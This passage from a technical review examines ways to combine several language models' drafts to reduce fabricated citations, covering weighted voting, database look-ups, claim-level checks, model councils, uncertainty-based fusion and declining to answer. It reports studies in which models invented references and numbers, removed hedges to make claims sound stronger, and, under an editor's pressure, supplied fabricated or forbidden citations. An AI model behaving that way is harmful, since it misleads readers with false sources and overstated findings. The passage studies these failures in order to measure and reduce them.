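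Models can fail to agree on a real paper even when all of them are shown it. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, 46% of the papers shown got votes from at most two of the eleven models, so a rule requiring three votes would have rejected them. If each model had picked its ten papers at random, the rule would have rejected only about 23%, so the models' shared preferences roughly doubled the number of real papers rejected.

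### Weighting votes for shared errors

A vote should count for less if it comes from a model that tends to make the same mistakes as another voter. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these shared mistakes among ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. The standard formula for the number of independent voters that n correlated voters are worth is

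n / (1 + (n−1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, this gives about 3.5, which is also the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Using models from different developers can therefore make their votes more independent, but choosing the most accurate model from each may undo part of the benefit.

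Weighting the models' votes can account for correlated errors. Suppose three models are equally accurate. Two come from the same developer, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, while the third model's errors are unrelated to theirs. The standard method for combining correlated estimates gives the two related models 26% of the weight each and the third 47%. If the system keeps a title only when it gets at least 60% of the weight, the two related models can't confirm a title on their own, but either can with the third. With equal weights, any two models would be enough.

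These weights have to be based on errors, because models also agree when they are right. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had by far the most similar lists, with 54% of their combined titles in common. They also had the lowest rates of unmatched citations, so much of the overlap may consist of real papers. Treating the two models as near-copies because their lists overlap would penalise them for being accurate.

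Measuring errors normally requires knowing which references are real. The Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method, avoids this by estimating how reliable each voter is from the pattern of agreement alone. Yao, Mathew and colleagues extended it in 2024 to combine answers from several language models, allowing for answers that are related in meaning. But the basic method assumes that voters make mistakes independently. If three models give the same invented reference and a fourth doesn't, the method may rate the fourth as unreliable.

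Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose the voting method. They found that the best method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does. Giving a small group that shares an error lower weights helps because the other judges can then outvote it. If all the models share their errors to the same degree, the method in the example above gives them equal weights, which makes it an ordinary vote.

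## Combining rules that check sources, work claim by claim or decline to answer

If several models invent the same title, a vote will treat it as confirmed. A database look-up avoids this problem because it checks whether the paper is listed, regardless of how many models name it. Other designs judge each claim separately, weigh answers by how uncertain the models are, or return nothing when no draft is good enough.

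### Looking references up before choosing

A system can put a look-up in front of the judge:

1. A program extracts every reference from every draft.
2. It searches databases for each one and compares the title, authors and year with the record it finds.
3. It deletes references that have no match, along with the sentences that depend on them.
4. The judge compares the shortened drafts and picks one.

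The order of the look-up and the judge's choice matters. If the judge chooses first, it can pick a draft because of an invented trial, which the later check then removes. A judge that favours long reference lists will mostly favour drafts with more real references if the look-up comes first.

When the program deletes an invented reference, it also has to delete the sentence that relies on it. Suppose a draft says that zinc shortened colds by two days in night-shift nurses and cites an invented trial. Deleting only the reference would leave an invented finding with no source, which is even harder for a reader to check.

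Look-ups take few resources compared with writing drafts, and four drafts with four references each need only 16. The bigger drawback is losing real papers that the databases don't contain or the program fails to match. If a quarter of the references in a pool are invented, deleting everything flagged by the rule-based checker in *HALLMARK*, backed by GPT-5.1, would lower that share to 0.9% and lose about 4% of the real papers. GPT-5.1 using look-ups without the fixed rules would lower it to 2.1%, but would also delete almost half of the real papers.

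Academic search tools can also stop the model from writing references. In the system that Szeider describes in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, a language model searches a bibliographic database and chooses an entry, which the program copies straight from the database. The model can't invent coauthors for an entry it doesn't write, but it can still choose the wrong paper.

### The same four drafts under different rules

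Suppose the nurse asks whether zinc shortens colds in night workers, which nobody has studied. Three real papers are relevant: two trials of zinc in the general population (P and Q) and a survey of colds among night workers (S). The models also invent three trials of zinc in night workers (X, Y and Z). The system collects four drafts:

- Draft 1 cites P, Q and X.
- Draft 2 cites P, Q, X and Y.
- Draft 3 cites P, S and Z, and wrongly presents S as evidence that zinc works.
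- Draft 4 cites only P and says that it knows of no trial in night workers.

The table counts the references the nurse would receive, assuming that look-ups are always correct and that synthesis adds nothing new. The last column covers a pool of only the first three drafts.

| Rule | Real | Invented | Invented, without draft 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the draft with the most references | 2 | 2 | 2 |
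| Pick with a perfect selector | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vote on whole drafts, breaking the tie at random (average) | 1.75 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Merge, keeping every reference | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Merge, keeping references that two or more drafts share | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Look up, then pick the draft with the most references left | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Look up, then merge, keeping every reference left | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only shared references fails here because drafts 1 and 2 both cite X, which is invented. It also drops S, which only one draft cites. Voting on whole drafts cannot pick a winner because no two drafts are the same.

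Without draft 4, every draft contains a fabrication, so even a perfect judge must choose a draft that has one. The look-up avoids this limit because it changes the drafts before the judge chooses.

The look-up doesn't catch the false claim about S. After it removes the invented trials, drafts 1, 2 and 3 have two references each, and a judge that counts references could pick any of them. If it picks draft 3, the nurse gets a real survey cited for a result it doesn't contain. Merging everything that passed the look-up would include the same false claim. To catch it, the system would have to open the survey and compare it with the sentence that cites it, which takes another model call for each citation and can also go wrong.

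### Allowing only supplied papers

A simpler rule forbids the writing model from citing anything outside a fixed list. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) tested such a rule on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.2. The models wrote related-work sections on six subtopics, using four real papers supplied in the prompt. None of the four covered the last two subtopics, but the prompt demanded at least one citation for every subtopic, which put the models under pressure to invent sources.

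In the ungated condition, the models could cite any literature. In the gated condition, they were instructed to cite only the four papers and to write a placeholder where these offered no support. A program then compared every cited identifier with the records of arXiv, a public archive of preprints.

| Model and condition | Fabricated citations | Unsupported subtopics marked with a placeholder |
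| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4o-mini, ungated | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| gpt-4o-mini, gated | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
| gpt-5.2, ungated | 34 of 135 (25.2%) | 0 of 30 |
| gpt-5.2, gated | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

The two gated conditions produced 168 citations, none of them fabricated. But gpt-4o-mini didn't fabricate any citations without the gate either, so the evidence that the gate prevents fabrication comes from gpt-5.2. With the gate, gpt-5.2 fabricated none of its 60 citations, but its true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 6%.

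The gate was only an instruction in the prompt. Jha and colleagues used look-ups to score the finished drafts, not to filter them, so the experiment doesn't directly test filtering by look-up before selection. Of gpt-5.2's 34 fabricated citations, only 7 had an identifier that didn't exist. The other 27 had a real paper's identifier but a different author or year. A filter that checked only whether an identifier exists would have passed those 27, and 21% of the remaining citations would still have been fabricated.

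Some of those 27 might count as errors rather than fabrications under the definition used here, because the model may have had a real paper in mind and given the wrong identifier. Jha and colleagues checked five of them by hand and judged all five to be fabrications. Depending on how we classify the 27, gpt-5.2's fabrication rate was between 5.2% and 25.2%.

The gate also excludes real papers. Without it, gpt-5.2 made 75 citations from outside the supplied list, of which 41 were to real papers it recalled from memory and 34 (45%) were fabricated. A filter that compared authors and years with the archive's records would have kept all 41, though nobody checked whether those papers supported the sentences that cited them. Given the 45% fabrication rate, a writer who can't look anything up may still be better off with the gate.

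Without the gate, gpt-4o-mini fabricated no citations, but it covered all 60 unsupported subtopics with confident prose that cited nothing. A citation check would have missed any facts the model invented in these passages.

In a preliminary test with made-up data, Jha and colleagues asked the models for results the data didn't contain, such as a p-value or the computing time. Without the gate, gpt-4o-mini invented a number for all 60 requests and gpt-5.2 for 22 of 30. With the gate, gpt-5.2 invented none, but gpt-4o-mini still invented numbers for 16 of 60. The gate is therefore less reliable for numbers than for citations, at least with the weaker model.

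### Keeping or dropping single claims

Picking a draft means accepting its bad claims along with its good ones. A claim-level rule can separate them:

1. A model splits each draft into claims, each with the source cited for it.
2. The system tests every claim with a look-up, a judge or a count of how many drafts agree.
3. It drops the claims that fail.
4. A model writes an answer from the claims that remain.

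If four drafts contain ten claims each, the second step can require up to 40 tests. The result depends on which test the system uses. Looking up the claims would remove X, Y and Z from the nurse's drafts, counting agreement would keep X, and a judge working from memory might keep all three.

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a looser version of this design. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answered each question separately. Grok 4.6, acting as an analyst, read the three answers and wrote notes on their claims, disagreements, calculations and named sources, followed by an outline. In a separate call, Grok 4.6 wrote the final answer from the question and the notes, without access to the original answers.

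The system saves the notes, so a reader can check whether a detail was lost in the analysis or in the writing. But the notes are free-form, and the analyst doesn't have to give a verdict on each claim. Its instructions are to separate supported claims from disputed ones and not to treat agreement as proof, but it can't look anything up. An invented trial with a plausible title could therefore reach the notes and then the answer. The writer could also invent something itself, since it is free to use what it remembers.

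Wu and colleagues tested the council on 100 research questions from DRACO, a benchmark with detailed marking criteria for each question. A DeepSeek model marked the answers. The council scored 70.98, which was 6.18 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.34 above Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 was only 0.47 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 1.61. The council needed five model calls per question, so a user who knew that Claude Opus 5 was the best of the three could have got about the same score with one call.

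The comparison with *direct fusion*, which merges the answers without the intermediate notes, is a better test of the claim-level step. The council scored 1.87 points higher over all 100 questions, but 1.69 points lower on an exploratory subset of 68 questions where the answers came back with the same model labels in both conditions. This implies that the council led by about 9.4 points on the other 32 questions. Its overall advantage therefore came entirely from questions where the two conditions may have used different versions of a model. Wu and colleagues say that the full comparison can't isolate the effect of the notes.

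The council was better than direct fusion at keeping details that only one of the three answers contained. It met 51.1% of the marking criteria that exactly one candidate met, compared with 43.7% for direct fusion. This helps when the detail is true, but it could be a problem for references. Most titles that only one model named in Naser's audit had no match, so a method that preserves rare details might also preserve more invented references. We can't tell from this experiment, because the scores combine accuracy, depth, presentation and citation quality, and nobody counted fabricated sources.

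The final writing step can also distort a claim that passed every test, for example by changing "zinc may shorten colds" to "zinc shortens colds" before it reaches the nurse. Jha and colleagues gave their two models a paragraph that already matched its data and asked them to make it more compelling. Without the gate, all 45 revisions added an unsupported number, added a superlative or removed a hedge. With the gate, 28 of 45 still did, mainly by removing hedges.

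### A council with a 7% hallucination rate

The newsletter article *WHEN ONE MODEL ISN’T ENOUGH (AND YOU KNOW IT)*, by guillermopower, reports that a council had a 7.0% hallucination rate on the HaluEval benchmark, compared with 12.0% for the best single model. These figures come from an earlier version of the paper by Wu and colleagues, then called *Council Mode*. The September 2026 version has a new title, different models and a different benchmark, and it no longer includes the HaluEval results.

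In the earlier version, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each prompt, and GLM-5.2 merged their answers. GPT-5.5 then split the merged answer into claims and checked each against reference information. The "hallucination rate" is the share of claims that this information didn't support, so it covers more than fabrication. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, but two human annotators checked 200 outputs and found its verdicts about as accurate on its own answers as on other models' answers.

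The size of the improvement is uncertain. One table lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the best single model, at 12.0%, with GPT-5.5 at 12.6%. Another lists GPT-5.5 as the best, at 10.8%. The council removed 35% of the unsupported claims if the baseline is 10.8%, and 42% if it is 12.0%. The paper also puts the council's lead on the hardest reasoning questions at 20.4 points, but the accuracies it reports (71.2% and 56.8%) differ by 14.4. The newsletter repeats the 20.4 figure. The public files don't include the individual answers, so outsiders can't recalculate the rates.

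If the figures are roughly right, a single model with web search would have done almost as well as the council:

| System | Unsupported claims | Typical response time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 10.8% | 3.8 s |
| Three copies of GPT-5.5, merged | 10.2% | 7.0 s |
| Three different models, majority vote | 9.5% | 6.2 s |
| One model with web search | 7.2% | 4.6 s |
| Three different models, merged | 7.0% | 7.5 s |
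| Three different models, merged, with web search | 4.5% | 8.6 s |

On the paper's cost index, the council without search cost about three times as much as the single model with search. The council with search did best, which suggests that search and merging remove partly different errors.

Some errors remained after merging. Wu and colleagues examined 500 answers for which at least one of the three models had been right. In 6.8% of them, GLM-5.2 adopted a hallucinated claim that only one model had made. In 9.6%, it resolved a disagreement incorrectly. They also examined 100 wrong final answers. In 41, the majority had overruled a model that was right, and in 19, all three models had made the same mistake.

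Anyone can run a council like this with public code. Wu and colleagues built theirs into Vectaix-AI, an open-source workspace. The 7.0% rate published for that system applies to the earlier design and counts unsupported claims, so users can't infer from it how many invented references to expect. In LLM Council, another public program, the models review each other's answers anonymously before a "chairman" model writes the final one. Anonymous review could prevent a model from favouring its own answer by name, but it gives the reviewers no new information about which papers exist.

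### Choosing the least uncertain answer

A system can also use how uncertain each model is about its own answer. Dey, Merugu and Kaveri (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion*, describe a method with four steps:

1. Test each model on sample questions with known answers. Measure its accuracy and how well its uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones.
2. Multiply the two measures and keep the models with the highest products.
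3. For each new question, collect an answer and an uncertainty score u, between 0 and 1, from each of these models.
4. Return the answer with the highest value of accuracy × (1 − u).

For example, suppose one model is right 60% of the time and has an uncertainty of 0.5 about a question, while another is right 45% of the time and has an uncertainty of 0.2. Their scores are 0.30 and 0.36, so the system returns the second model's answer. The formula can therefore favor a less accurate model when its uncertainty about a question is low enough.

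Dey and colleagues tried three measures of uncertainty. *Perplexity* is high when the model assigned low probability to its own words. *Semantic entropy* is high when repeated answers differ in meaning, as with the entropy used in consortium voting. Haloscope checks the model's hidden states for signs of hallucination. The table shows accuracy on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and facts from the news (FACTOR-news).

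| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | FACTOR-news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 41.7% | 65.6% | 61.4% |
| Best of seven earlier methods | 54.2% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| Uncertainty-Aware Fusion, perplexity | 56.5% | 76.0% | 72.5% |
| Uncertainty-Aware Fusion, semantic entropy | 51.3% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
| Uncertainty-Aware Fusion, Haloscope | 60.8% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

The method beat majority voting with all three uncertainty measures. It beat the best earlier method on all three benchmarks only with Haloscope, and on none with semantic entropy. Its value therefore depends on how good the uncertainty scores are. On TruthfulQA, perplexity separated Mistral 7B's right and wrong answers barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.51), while Haloscope reached 0.78.

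The computation required grows with the number of models, and semantic entropy also requires several answers from each one. Haloscope needs hidden states, so it works only with models that the developer can run directly. Accuracy was highest with the best three to five of the six models and fell when the system included the rest.

These results all measure accuracy, and all six models are small and old. The rule would probably remove invented references that the model was unsure about and let through those it was confident about. Dey and colleagues didn't use models' own statements of confidence because models tend to be overconfident, as Alrajeh's models were about wrong legal citations.

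The rule also always returns an answer. Suppose both models in the example are guessing, with uncertainties of 0.95 and 0.90. Their scores fall to 0.03 and 0.045, and the system returns the second answer, although both scores are so low that it probably shouldn't return either. Requiring a minimum score would fix this.

### Returning no answer or no citation

In the earlier example, where 10% of questions cause a fabrication in every draft, even a perfect selector with four drafts had to return a fabrication on 10.2% of questions. Suppose the rule can now decline to answer, and does so on 80% of the questions where every draft contains a fabrication and mistakenly on 5% of the others. If its choices are otherwise perfect, the nurse sees a fabrication on 2.0% of questions. She gets no answer on about 13%, including 4.5% where a clean draft was available. Of the answers she gets, 2.3% contain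 a fabrication.

To decline on the right questions, the rule needs a signal that works when all the drafts are bad. A judge's own scores may not be enough, because Ji and colleagues found that their judge did worst where correct drafts were rarest. A look-up depends less on the judge's knowledge. If it finds no match for any of the trials of zinc in night workers that the drafts cite, the system can report that it found none. That report would be misleading if the only real trial is missing from the database.

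How sure the system should be before it answers depends on how much harm a fabrication does. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that makes this explicit. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, where t is a stated confidence target. An answer with a probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

p − (1−p)·t/(1−t),

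which is positive only if p is greater than t. A combining rule can apply the same calculation to each reference. If an invented reference does nine times as much harm as a real one does good, t is 0.9. By the match rates in Naser's audit (87.4% for titles that two models named, 91.8% for three), the rule should keep a title only if at least three models name it. If an invention does only four times as much harm, t is 0.8 and two models are enough. On obscure topics, agreement is probably weaker evidence, so the rule would need more of it.

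Readers usually lose less when a model leaves out a single citation than when it withholds the whole answer. The placeholders in *Paper Pilot*, for example, keep the supported parts of the text and show where a source is missing. But a later step can reverse the decision to leave a citation out. A judge that scores completeness could rank a draft without placeholders higher, and a user could ask the model to fill them in.

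Jha and colleagues tested the second possibility by telling the models that the editor wouldn't accept placeholders and wanted a real citation for each one. The weaker model, gpt-4o-mini, supplied a fabricated or forbidden citation for 26 of 36 unsupported subtopics, and 4 of its citations were fabricated. gpt-5.2 supplied forbidden citations for 2 of 24 and fabricated none. Otherwise it refused to cite papers outside the supplied set and asked for at least one suitable paper for each subtopic.
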